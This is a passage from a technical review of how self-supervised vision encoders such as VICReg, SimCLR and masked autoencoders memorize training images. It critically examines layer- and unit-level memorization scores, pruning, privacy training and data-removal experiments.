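Developers usually discard the projector, so people who use the encoder don't receive any memorized links stored in it. VICReg may store most of its links in the projector, but SimCLR's backbone reveals about as much as its projector.

### From the projector to the backbone

Meehan and colleagues ran the déjà vu test on the outputs of VICReg's backbone and each of the three layers in its projector. Nearly all the memorization appeared in the projector's last two layers. With the backbone or the projector's first layer, the target model led to the right object about as often as the reference model, so the score was close to zero.

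This pattern is likely because the loss acts most directly on the projector's output, where it pulls together two crops of the same image even if one shows a bird and the other shows the water beside it. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) ran a classifier on a million pairs of ImageNet crops and estimated that about 15% show different things, such as grass and a hedgehog.

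The backbone may hold memorized information even if its score is near zero. The projector receives only the backbone's output, so it can give one patch of water a representation close to those of swans only if that output contains something specific to the patch. The projector's parameters may store the link between this feature and the swan, in which case discarding the projector removes the link. But the backbone's output may also contain the link in a form that the neighbour vote misses, because the distance between two representations depends mostly on other features. A small network trained on public images to name hidden objects from the backbone's output might detect it.

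SimCLR's backbone and projector have similar déjà vu scores. Meehan and colleagues think this is because SimCLR's projector has only two layers, so the backbone is closer to the loss. They repeated their dam example using only the backbone, and crops of still or running water again led to dams with the target model but not the reference model. They conclude that withholding the projector may not be enough to protect training images.

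Meehan and colleagues describe this as reconstruction from a low-scoring backbone, but the score is low only compared with that of VICReg's projector. They show no reconstructions from VICReg's backbone, so it is unclear whether anyone could recover training images from a backbone that scores near zero.

### Ordinary correlations in the projector

The projector also captures more of the correlations that hold across many images. Aubret and colleagues cut single objects out of photographs and measured how similarly an encoder represents different objects, such as a fork and food. They compared these similarities with how often the objects appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

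For VICReg, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.03 in the backbone, 0.15 and 0.17 in the projector's first two layers, and −0.03 in its last layer. But the déjà vu score is high in the last layer. This suggests that the score there reflects more than knowledge of which objects go together, although the two studies used different VICReg encoders.

Aubret and colleagues also point out that DINOv2's developers have not released its projector. Outsiders can therefore test only the backbone, where a VICReg-like pattern would be hardest to detect.

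### LayerMem

To locate memorization inside the backbone, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, apply SSLMem's comparison of alignment to every layer. Let $f^l$ and $g^l$ be the outputs of two encoders after layer $l$, where $f$ trained on picture $x$ and $g$ did not. The picture's score at that layer is

$$s_l(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g^l,x)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f^l,x)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g^l,x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f^l,x)}$$

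LayerMem is the average score over a set of training pictures $D'$:

$$\mathrm{LayerMem}(l) = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'} s_l(x)$$

A score of 0 means both encoders place the picture's views equally far apart. A score of 0.5 means the views are three times as far apart in the encoder that did not train on the picture as in the one that did.

Each layer builds on the ones before it, so LayerMem accumulates. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate the increase from one layer to the next:

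$$\Delta\mathrm{LayerMem}(l) = \mathrm{LayerMem}(l)-\mathrm{LayerMem}(l-1)$$

The table shows their results for a ResNet9, a small network with eight convolutional layers, trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The fourth column is an average over 100 random training pictures. A shortcut connection after the fourth layer adds 0.002, and the fifth layer's increase is measured from there.

| Layer | 50 least memorized pictures | 50 most memorized pictures | LayerMem | Increase |
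|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.144 | 0.091 | – |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.225 | 0.123 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.308 | 0.154 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.402 | 0.183 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.479 | 0.212 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.599 | 0.246 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.697 | 0.276 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.073 | 0.817 | 0.308 | 0.032 |

A picture that scores 0.817 has views almost ten times as far apart in the encoder that did not train on it as in the one that did. The score is probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the 50 pictures by their SSLMem scores, which are computed from the encoder's final output. Chance differences at the end of the network would therefore have helped some pictures get into the group.

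Memorization increases steadily from layer to layer, and no single layer accounts for much of it. The increases are all between 0.027 and 0.034. Wang and colleagues single out layer 6 because its increase is the largest, but the order could easily be due to chance, since the scores of individual layers had standard deviations of about 0.01 in a similar experiment with a ResNet-18.

SimCLR's projector adds only 0.008 to the ResNet9's score. This fits the déjà vu results for SimCLR, where the backbone and projector also score about the same. Wang and colleagues did not test VICReg, where the projector seems to matter most.

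The pattern is similar in larger networks. In ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, LayerMem rises from 0.038 in the first layer to 0.304 in the last with SimCLR, and from 0.040 to 0.309 with DINO.

### What an increase means

A layer can raise the score without storing anything about the training pictures. Suppose a picture's views are 0.8 apart in $f$ and 1.0 apart in $g$, which gives a score of 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. The next layer is identical in both encoders and discards the effect of tint, which reduces both distances by 0.5. The score rises to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, because the layer removed variation that had partly hidden an existing difference between the encoders.

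Wang and colleagues replaced one layer in both encoders with the same layer from an encoder trained on STL10, another set of small photographs. The replacement could not have memorized the CIFAR-10 pictures, and LayerMem at that layer fell. But they report that $\Delta$LayerMem was not much affected. If that includes $\Delta$LayerMem at the replaced layer, much of what it measures is not storage in that layer.

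The measure was also checked by replacing several layers at once and testing a linear probe. Accuracy fell most when the layers with the largest increases were replaced. This shows that those layers matter for recognizing objects, but they could matter because of their general features rather than anything they memorized.

### Which pictures each layer memorizes

The first and last layers mostly memorize different images. Wang and colleagues listed the 100 most memorized images for each layer of the ResNet9. Layers 7 and 8 had 94 in common, but layers 1 and 8 had only 16.

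Training the encoders with different random seeds gave two lists of the 100 most memorized pictures for the last layer, and the lists had 90 pictures in common, far more than chance would produce. The scores are therefore quite repeatable, at least for the most memorized pictures in this small SimCLR encoder. This makes noisy scores a less likely explanation for the low agreement between training methods, which probably do memorize partly different pictures.

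### Vision transformers

A vision transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by fully connected layers. Attention combines information from different patches of the image, while the fully connected layers process each patch separately. Wang and colleagues measured memorization in both parts of a small masked autoencoder with 12 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Block | Increase in attention layer | Increase in fully connected layers | LayerMem at end of block |
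|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.304 |

The fully connected layers have a larger increase than attention in every block from the second onwards. Their increases over those 11 blocks sum to 0.189, about 69% of the total, compared with 0.085 for attention.

The fully connected layers may account for most of the increase in memorization largely because they are larger. In a standard vision transformer, they have about twice as many parameters as the attention layers, so the increase per parameter is nearly the same in both. The result therefore does not show that fully connected layers are especially prone to memorizing.

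### UnitMem

Wang and colleagues also developed a score for single units. A unit is one neuron in a fully connected layer or one channel in a convolutional layer, and its activation is the strength of its response to a picture. Let $\mu_u(x)$ be the average activation of unit $u$ over ten random views of picture $x$. UnitMem compares the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean for all the other pictures, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

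$$\mathrm{UnitMem}(u) = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The activations in this example are invented.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Bus | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Bicycle | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| **Mean of the other four** | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| **UnitMem** | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Unit A gets a high score because it responds strongly only to the traffic cone, while Unit B gets a low score because it responds to everything with wheels.

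UnitMem stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative. If the highest activation were 0.5 and the mean of the rest were −0.1, the score would be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, a 2025 study of image generators, therefore uses absolute values and leaves out layers with no activation function. Wang and colleagues apply UnitMem to the last fully connected layer of their transformers, which normally has no activation function, and they do not mention negative values in their definition.

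### Single pictures or whole classes

ClassMem uses the same formula as UnitMem, but with the unit's average activation for each class in place of its activation for each picture:

$$\mathrm{ClassMem}(u) = \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\text{rest}}}{c_{\max}+c_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $c_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the other class averages.

Wang and colleagues compared units' memorization of single images (UnitMem) with their memorization of classes (ClassMem) in two ResNet9 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with SimCLR and one with labels. In the SimCLR encoder, most units in every layer had a higher UnitMem than ClassMem. The network trained with labels was similar in its early layers, but in its later layers most units had a higher ClassMem. Wang and colleagues conclude that units in self-supervised encoders mainly memorize single images, while units in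 the later layers of supervised networks mainly memorize classes.

Comparing the two scores is risky, because a unit that responds to a whole class also gets a high UnitMem. For example, in a dataset of 10,000 pictures split equally into 100 classes, a unit with an activation of 1 for every picture in one class and 0 for all others has a ClassMem of 1 and a UnitMem of 0.98. Its UnitMem is that high because the other 99 pictures in the class barely raise the mean activation over the remaining 9,999 pictures.

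With 100 equal classes and the same non-negative activations, ClassMem cannot exceed UnitMem by more than about 0.02, because the strongest single picture activates a unit at least as much as the average picture in the strongest class does. Yet Wang and colleagues describe the reversal in later supervised layers as drastic. If the gap is larger than 0.02, it must come partly from a difference in measurement. The reason may be that UnitMem averages over altered views, while ClassMem is defined on unaltered pictures.

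Comparing the same score across the two networks is safer. ClassMem rises sharply in the later layers of the supervised network but only slightly in those of the SimCLR encoder. This supports the conclusion that training with labels makes late units respond to classes, as one would expect.

In *Captured by Captions*, Wang and colleagues measured UnitMem in transformers trained on COCO. It was very high in the late layers of the supervised model, higher than in either CLIP or DINO. They interpret this as memorization of individual pictures, but units that respond to whole classes would produce the same result.

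### Could a picture outside the training set score as high?

UnitMem does not compare the encoder with a reference model, so a high score does not prove memorization. Unit A might score highly because the encoder memorized the traffic cone, or because the unit detects bright orange and no other picture contains much of it. In the second case, an encoder that never trained on the cone could have a unit that responds to it just as strongly.

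The first layer gives good reason to suspect that this happens. Wang and colleagues calculated UnitMem separately for the 50 most and 50 least memorized images, as ranked by SSLMem.

| Layer of ResNet9 | UnitMem, most memorized pictures | UnitMem, least memorized pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.507 | 0.235 |
| Last | 0.522 | 0.248 |

Each unit in the first layer processes only 3 by 3 pixels at a time, and the whole layer has just 896 parameters, so it can hardly recognize a particular photograph. More likely, highly memorized pictures activate these units because they tend to have unusually extreme colours or textures, and would do so even if the encoder had not trained on them. LayerMem, which uses a reference model, more than triples between the first and last layers, while UnitMem, which does not use one, hardly changes.

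In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether units with high UnitMem scores simply detect a shared feature, such as wheels. They calculated UnitMem on 1,000 pictures from STL10, about 30% of which showed wheels, and again on sets where nearly all did. A unit that responded equally to every wheel would score about 0.54 on the mixed set and close to 0 on the others. The last layer's average fell only from 0.409 on the mixed set to 0.397 on the set of cars alone, so most units are not wheel detectors. But the result doesn't show whether an unusual car from outside the training set would also activate these units.

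Training with differential privacy, which limits each image's influence on the model, lowered the average UnitMem score. This suggests that memorization contributes to the score. Some units still scored high at the strictest privacy setting, either because even that setting was fairly loose or because those units respond to unusual features in general.

Wang and colleagues do not report UnitMem for a held-out set. An easy check would be to calculate the score twice in the same encoder, once with training images and once with an equal number of test images. Only the difference between the two scores would be evidence of memorization.

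### Fine-tuning a unit on one picture

To validate UnitMem, Wang and colleagues made an encoder memorize a picture and checked whether the score rose. They used SimSiam, a self-supervised method that, like BYOL, does not push the representations of different pictures apart and so can train on a single picture. They chose one highly active unit and one inactive unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, then trained only that layer on a test picture for 1,000 epochs. They trained the whole layer because their software could not train one unit alone.

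| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Active unit, before and after | Inactive unit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One test picture | 0.754 → 0.826 | 0 → 0.011 |
| 300 test pictures | 0.754 → 0.828 | 0 → 0.051 |
| 300 copies of one picture | 0.754 → 0.862 | 0 → 0.081 |

Both units' UnitMem scores rose, and Wang and colleagues report no change in the other units. At best, this shows that training on a picture can raise the score, not that a high score means the encoder trained on the picture.

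The values for the inactive unit are also hard to reconcile with the formula. If only the fine-tuned picture activated it, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ would be 0 and UnitMem would be 1, however weak the activation. A value of 0.011 would mean that all the pictures activated the unit almost equally. The numbers may be raw activations instead, since the captions for two of the three experiments refer to $\mu_{\max}$ rather than UnitMem.

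Wang and colleagues picked the test picture that most strongly activated the high-scoring unit, and they say that it "remains" the strongest after fine-tuning. The unit's strongest activator therefore seems to have been a picture that the encoder had never trained on, even before fine-tuning. It is not clear whether they compared this picture with training pictures or only with other test pictures. Still, this is the closest thing in the study to a held-out check, and it counts against treating high activation as a sign of memorization.

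### Editing the network

A more direct way to locate memorization is to change part of a network and see whether the memorized information disappears. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with labels. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorization.

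Merullo and colleagues split the parameters of the fully connected layers into directions and estimated how sensitive the loss was to each one, averaged over 10,000 pictures. Directions that many pictures rely on have a high average sensitivity, while those that matter for only a few memorized pictures have a low one, even if they are crucial for those few. They removed the low-sensitivity directions from the first and last blocks.

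| | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels reproduced | 81.6 | 3.5 |
| True labels given for the same pictures | 10.5 | 66.5 |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 67.0 | 71.7 |

When Merullo and colleagues edited only the fully connected layers, the network lost nearly all the memorized labels and became more accurate. This is much stronger evidence of where information is held than a high activation is, but the information here was labels, which a self-supervised encoder never receives. The experiment also does not show that attention layers matter less, because they were not edited.

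Research on diffusion models suggests caution even with interventions. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that very different inputs can make a model generate the same memorized image through different patterns of activation, and concludes that the apparent location of the image is an illusion. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues the opposite. The attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) that it selects contain 61% of the memorization neurons found by an earlier method, and 77% in the first four layers. But two methods can agree on the location they find with one input and still miss other activation patterns that produce the same image.

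Image encoders may have the same problem, since a memorized link might be detectable from several crops of a photograph. To test this, researchers could remove the suspected layers or units from a self-supervised encoder and repeat the déjà vu test with several background crops per picture. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment. Wang and colleagues did remove high-scoring units, but they measured only the loss of accuracy and did not test whether the encoder still revealed anything about its training pictures.

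## Whether encoders need to memorize to work well

Wang and colleagues argue that removing memorized information from an encoder would also make it less useful. They write in the title of their 2024 paper that memorization "improves" performance on later tasks, but they call it "essential" in the abstract and "required" in a heading. The last two claims are stronger, because memorization could help an encoder without being necessary if another training method reached the same accuracy with less of it.

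### The argument in five steps

The argument extends Feldman's account of the long tail to encoders:

1. Encoders memorize unusual images more strongly than ordinary ones.
2. Memorizing an unusual image brings the representations of its views close together.
3. A new image that resembles the memorized one then gets a similar representation, so a classifier can give both the same label.
4. Later tasks include enough such images to affect accuracy.
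5. The encoder could not have learned to handle them from its other training images.

The second step is close to true by definition when SSLMem is the measure. For the third, Wang and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that gives each image the label of the class with the nearest average representation. They let the unusual training image $x$ be the only example of its class, so that the class average is $f(x)$. Their earlier bound places a similar new image $z$ within $L\beta+c$ of $f(x)$, where $c$ limits the distance between the views of $x$ and $L\beta$ allows for the difference between the two images. They then assume that the classes are far enough apart. Written out, a sufficient condition for the right label is

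$$L\beta + c < \tfrac{1}{2}\min_k \lVert f(x)-\mu_k\rVert$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average representation of another class $k$. Suppose the nearest other class is 0.8 away and $L\beta$ is 0.1. An encoder with $c=0.2$ is certain to get $z$ right, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. An encoder with $c=0.5$ has no such guarantee, although it may still get $z$ right.

This argument supports alignment rather than memorization, because the condition depends on how close together the encoder places the views of $x$, whether or not it had to train on $x$ to do so. An encoder that had learned from other pictures to align such images would have the same guarantee and a memorization score of zero. The case for memorization therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, which only experiments can test. Wang and colleagues say that the theory shows a potential correlation, and they leave a more thorough treatment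 to future work.

### Accuracy and memorization often rise together

More accurate encoders tend to have higher memorization scores (SSLMem). With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, linear-probe accuracy is 71.1% for a ResNet-18, 77.1% for a ResNet-50 and 81.2% for a wider ResNet-50, and the memorization scores rise in the same order. For masked autoencoders, both the score and the accuracy are highest when 75% of each image is masked. Accuracy is 67.4% with 75% masked, 62.1% with 50% and 58.8% with 90%.

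The correlation between memorization and accuracy could have a common cause, since a larger network or a better-chosen training task may help an encoder learn both general features and individual details. More memorization also doesn't always accompany higher accuracy. SSLMem keeps rising late in training after accuracy has levelled off, so that part of the memorization seems to add nothing. Among the self-supervised methods that Meehan and colleagues compared, BYOL had both the lowest déjà vu score and the most accurate backbone.

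### Removing the most memorized images

Wang and colleagues looked for a causal effect by removing memorized images from the training set. They trained two masked autoencoders on separate sets of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ranked the first encoder's training images by SSLMem. They removed the top 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 images and trained again, then repeated the process, removing equal numbers of random images instead.

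Removing memorized images lowered linear-probe accuracy more than removing random ones. This was true on CIFAR-10 and also on CIFAR-100 and STL10, whose images the encoder had not trained on. The pattern was the same when the encoders trained on CIFAR-100 or STL10 instead. Wang and colleagues plot these results without printing the values, but report numbers for a larger masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet.

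| Later task | Nothing removed | 10,000 memorized | 10,000 random | 20,000 memorized | 20,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories (%) | 68.2 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| Kinds of food (%) | 59.0 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| Kinds of flower (%) | 60.1 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 55.3 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Depth estimation (error) | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

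Segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image. Its score, mIoU, is the area where the predicted and true regions for a category overlap, divided by the area covered by either, and averaged over categories. For depth, a lower error is better.

Much of the drop in performance comes from having fewer pictures. These encoders trained on at most about 100,000, so removing 20,000 took away at least a fifth. Segmentation scores fell 1.0 point when random pictures were removed and 1.6 points when memorized ones were removed, so the choice of pictures accounts for 0.6 points. On ImageNet categories, it accounts for 4.0 of the 9.3 points lost.

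The 4.0 points are well outside the variation between runs, which is about 1 point. The segmentation and depth results are less certain, because Wang and colleagues report no variation for them. After fine-tuning the encoders for segmentation, they also ran the ImageNet probe again, and the gap between memorized and random removal was only 1.1 points. Further training on another task seems to remove most of the difference. (The starting accuracy of 68.2% is hard to square with the 60.4% that they list elsewhere for the same method, backbone and dataset, but the comparison with random removal does not depend on it.)

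So the choice of pictures matters, at least for classification, but this doesn't show that memorization is the reason. Removing a picture removes everything the encoder would have learned from it, including features that help with other pictures. Suppose a photograph of a swan in snow is one of the few in the training set with a white animal on a white background. Without it, the encoder may become worse at finding the outlines of pale animals, which has little to do with storing details of that swan.

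Removing memorized images from the training set does not necessarily reduce memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that when they removed the most exposed examples from classifiers' training data, other examples that had been safe became exposed. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of the retrained encoders but not their memorization scores, so their experiment compares encoders trained on different data without establishing that they memorized different amounts.

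### Are unusual images the useful ones?

Wang and colleagues also trained SimCLR on only the most memorized images. An encoder trained on all 25,000 images reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.2% for one trained on the 20,000 most memorized and 59.7% for one trained on the 12,000 most memorized. They suggest that memorization scores could help people choose smaller training sets. But they give no results for random sets of the same sizes, so 20,000 random images might have done just as well.

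Joshi and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which images to keep. They estimate a rough category for each image, then keep the images whose views most resemble those of others in the same category. The images they drop tend to show uncommon poses or angles. With SimCLR, they could drop 20% of CIFAR-100 or 40% of STL10 without lowering accuracy, and their selections beat random ones of the same size by over 3%. With BYOL, dropping 20% of STL10 raised accuracy by 2%.

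Their reasoning is that a typical image can stand in for many others. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the average distance between views of images $i$ and $j$. If an encoder trains only on a subset $S$ of a category, they show that the extra alignment error over the whole category is at most proportional to

$$\sum_{i\notin S}\;\min_{j\in S} d_{i,j}$$

Each image left out adds its distance from the nearest kept image to the sum. If there is room to keep one more image, keeping an outlier removes one large term, while keeping an image from the middle of a large group shrinks the terms for the whole group.

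Both studies could be right. Wang and colleagues used masked autoencoders for their comparison with random removal, while Joshi and Mirzasoleiman used SimCLR and similar methods that match two views of the same image. Being similar to other images is also different from having a low memorization score. Still, Joshi and Mirzasoleiman's results make it hard to argue that self-supervised encoders in general depend most on unusual training images.

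### Penalizing alignment

A more direct test keeps every picture in the training set and discourages the encoder from memorizing it. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(f,x) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}(f,x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''\sim\mathrm{Aug}(x)}\left[d\left(f(x'),f(x'')\right)\right]$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls when the two views are further apart, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. As $\lambda$ increased, both SSLMem and linear-probe accuracy fell in masked autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

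But alignment also makes these encoders useful. The penalty applies to every training picture, and an encoder can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to tint or cropping in general. Suppose the views of a picture are 0.20 apart in an encoder that trained on it and 0.50 apart in one that did not. With the penalty, the distances might be 0.50 and 0.65. The difference has halved from 0.30 to 0.15, but the encoder that never trained on the picture now aligns its views less well too. That alone could lower accuracy.

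Wang and colleagues point out that the drop in accuracy fits earlier theory, in which better alignment leads to better results on later tasks. Weaker alignment alone could therefore explain the drop, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of memorization. Penalizing an encoder for how much better it aligns its training images than comparable new ones would come closer.

### Training with differential privacy

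Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure. It limits how much any one picture can change the probability of any result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one picture, and let $O$ be any set of encoders that the procedure $\mathcal{A}$ might produce. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all such $D$, $D'$ and $O$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in O]$$

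In practice, the guarantee usually adds a tiny probability to the right-hand side. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose that 20% of encoders trained without a certain photograph let someone identify the swan in it from the water beside it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring the tiny added probability, training on the photograph can raise that share to at most $20\%\times e^{0.1}$, or about 22%.

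The guarantee holds for every test of the encoder, including tests not yet invented. The encoder can still learn correlations from thousands of pictures, such as the one between lakes and water birds. The guarantee covers one picture at a time, so if the training set contains two copies of the swan photograph, the limit for the pair is $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

To get this guarantee, developers limit how much each picture can influence each update of the network, then add random noise. This is easiest with masked autoencoders because each picture has its own loss, whereas in many other self-supervised methods a picture affects the loss for its whole batch. Wang and colleagues therefore trained masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs.

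| Privacy setting | SSLMem | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 69.4 |
| $\varepsilon=20$ | 0.182 | 54.2 |
| $\varepsilon=8$ | 0.107 | 33.7 |

The stricter setting cut memorization by about two thirds but also halved accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this as another sign that encoders learn worse without memorization.

Neither setting gives a strong formal guarantee. With $\varepsilon=8$, a result that has a 0.01% chance when a picture is left out of training could have up to a 30% chance when it is included. With $\varepsilon=20$, a one-in-a-billion chance could rise to almost 50%. The measured drop in memorization is much larger than these limits guarantee, and it probably comes from the noise and the caps themselves.

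But the noise disturbs all learning, including that of features that thousands of pictures share. It does the most harm with small batches, because averaging over more pictures dilutes it. Wang and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 is too small for the large batches that the method's developers used, so accuracy could fall much less on a bigger dataset.

An encoder that has learned very little will also have a low memorization score. One could test whether this explains the drop in memorization by stopping ordinary training when accuracy reaches 54.2% and comparing the encoder's SSLMem score with 0.182. If the two scores were about the same, poor learning would be enough to explain the drop.

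### Pruning the units with high scores

In *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet9 encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, then pruned it by setting the output of some units to zero. They pruned the units with the highest UnitMem scores, those with the lowest, or random ones. Without pruning, linear-probe accuracy was 70.4%.

| Units removed | Highest UnitMem (%) | Random (%) | Lowest UnitMem (%) |
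|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each layer | 53.0 | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| 20% of each layer | 48.3 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| 10% of the whole network | 49.2 | 56.8 | 62.6 |

The order was the same on SVHN and STL10. Random pruning varied by only about 1 to 2 points across ten trials on CIFAR-10, so chance does not explain the order.

The way UnitMem is calculated might explain the results in the table. The score compares a unit's strongest response with its average response to the other pictures. If a unit scores 0.1, its strongest response is only about 22% above that average, so it responds to most pictures in much the same way. A unit with the same output for every picture would give a linear probe no information, and removing it should do little harm. Units with high scores respond differently to different pictures, so they carry more information of every kind. The results would therefore be likely even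 if no unit had memorized anything.

A fairer test would compare units whose outputs vary equally but that depend to different degrees on having been trained on particular images. That would require a reference model, which UnitMem does not use.

Merullo and colleagues' editing experiment had the opposite result, with their classifier becoming more accurate after it lost its memorized labels. But those labels were random, so they could only reduce accuracy, and the experiment provides little evidence about memorized details of real photographs.

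### Lower déjà vu scores at little cost

Meehan and colleagues reduced memorization by changing VICReg's invariance weight or SimCLR's temperature, without removing images or adding noise, and linear-probe accuracy hardly changed. VICReg's backbone also works well with little memorization. Its déjà vu score is close to zero even with the default weights, yet a linear probe is more accurate on it than on the projector, where the score is high.

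An encoder can therefore be useful without revealing hidden objects through its nearest neighbours, though it may still memorize in other ways. Meehan and colleagues did not measure how much better the encoders aligned their training pictures than other pictures, so SSLMem might have stayed high when they changed the weights. Average accuracy could also hide a loss on rare images, where memorization should help most according to Feldman's account. If such images make up 2% of a test set and accuracy on them falls from 50% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points.

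### Wrong captions and mismatched sounds

Models that learn from several kinds of data provide the clearest cases of less memorization with no loss of performance. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang and colleagues varied the number of captions per picture when they trained CLIP on COCO. Going from one caption to five lowered the average memorization score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 63.1% to 64.9%. Adding five computer-generated pictures lowered the score to 0.417, with an accuracy of 64.8%.

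These reductions are at most 5%, so they don't show that the other 95% is useless. Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training also lowered memorization and raised accuracy, up to a point.

When Wang and colleagues removed up to 100 of the most memorized image-caption pairs from COCO and trained again, accuracy rose sharply compared with removing pairs at random. The advantage shrank as they removed more, and became a disadvantage somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs. On a sample from CC3M, a larger collection of captioned web pictures, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. They suggest that the most memorized pairs mostly have wrong captions, which harm the model, and that the next most memorized are unusual but correct pairs, which help it.

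In *MultiMem*, Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026) extended the work to models that learn from three or four kinds of data. One of them, AudioCLIP, learned from 7,000 recordings of city sounds, with text labels and pictures of the sounds' frequencies. Partway through training, the researchers found the 5% of examples that the model had memorized most and added noise to their representations. The average memorization score fell from 0.332 to 0.262, and the share of searches with the right text among the top five results rose from 36.9% to 43.3%.

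To check whether noise helps in general, they added the same amount to random examples, and the share was almost unchanged at 37.2%. Adding it to the examples with the highest loss gave 39.9%. The benefit therefore depends on which examples get the noise. The most memorized examples in these models tend to combine barely related sounds, pictures and text, so weakening them is rather like correcting wrong labels.

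An encoder trained only on images has no wrong captions to learn, and the two views in each training pair always come from the same photograph. The nearest equivalent to a wrong caption is a pair of crops with no general connection between them, such as one of plain water and one of a black swan. Giving such pairs less weight might reduce déjà vu memorization with little loss of performance, but the results for captions and sounds do not establish that it would.

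The need to memorize may also depend on the amount of data. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how accurately random labels for the training examples can be predicted from a network, and tests a training penalty that suppresses it. The penalty improved test accuracy when data was plentiful or labels were noisy. It did not help with small training sets, even though memorization was strongest there, because the network relied instead on misleading features that the few examples happened to share. The removal and privacy experiments on image encoders all used small training sets, so they may overstate how much a large encoder needs to memorize.

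### What kind of memorization each experiment concerns

| Experiment | Measure of memorization | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing images | SSLMem, used to choose the images | Everything else those images teach |
| Alignment penalty | SSLMem | Alignment of all images, including new ones |
| Differential privacy | SSLMem | Noise in every update |
| Pruning | UnitMem, without a reference model | General features in the same units |
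| Loss weights and temperature | Déjà vu test | Balance between pulling views together and keeping pictures apart |
| More captions, noise on examples | Match between picture, text or sound | Variety of the data, influence of wrong pairs |

The experiments suggesting that encoders need to memorize mostly concern alignment, which is how close together an encoder places different views of the same image. The experiments suggesting otherwise concern hidden objects or mismatched data, so all of these results can be correct. For example, an encoder may need to place the views of an unusual photograph close together, but its output for a patch of water may not need to reveal that the photograph also contained a swan. Even for alignment, the evidence shows only that certain images are useful and that certain ways of suppressing memorization are harmful, not that an encoder has to memorize those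 images to benefit from them.

Extending the loss-weight experiment would be a good way to test whether encoders need to memorize, because it lowers one kind of memorization without an obvious downside. Researchers could train VICReg with several invariance weights, measure both SSLMem and the déjà vu score at the backbone, and report accuracy separately for common and rare test images. If SSLMem also fell while accuracy on rare images held up, that would be strong evidence against the claim that encoders need to memorize.
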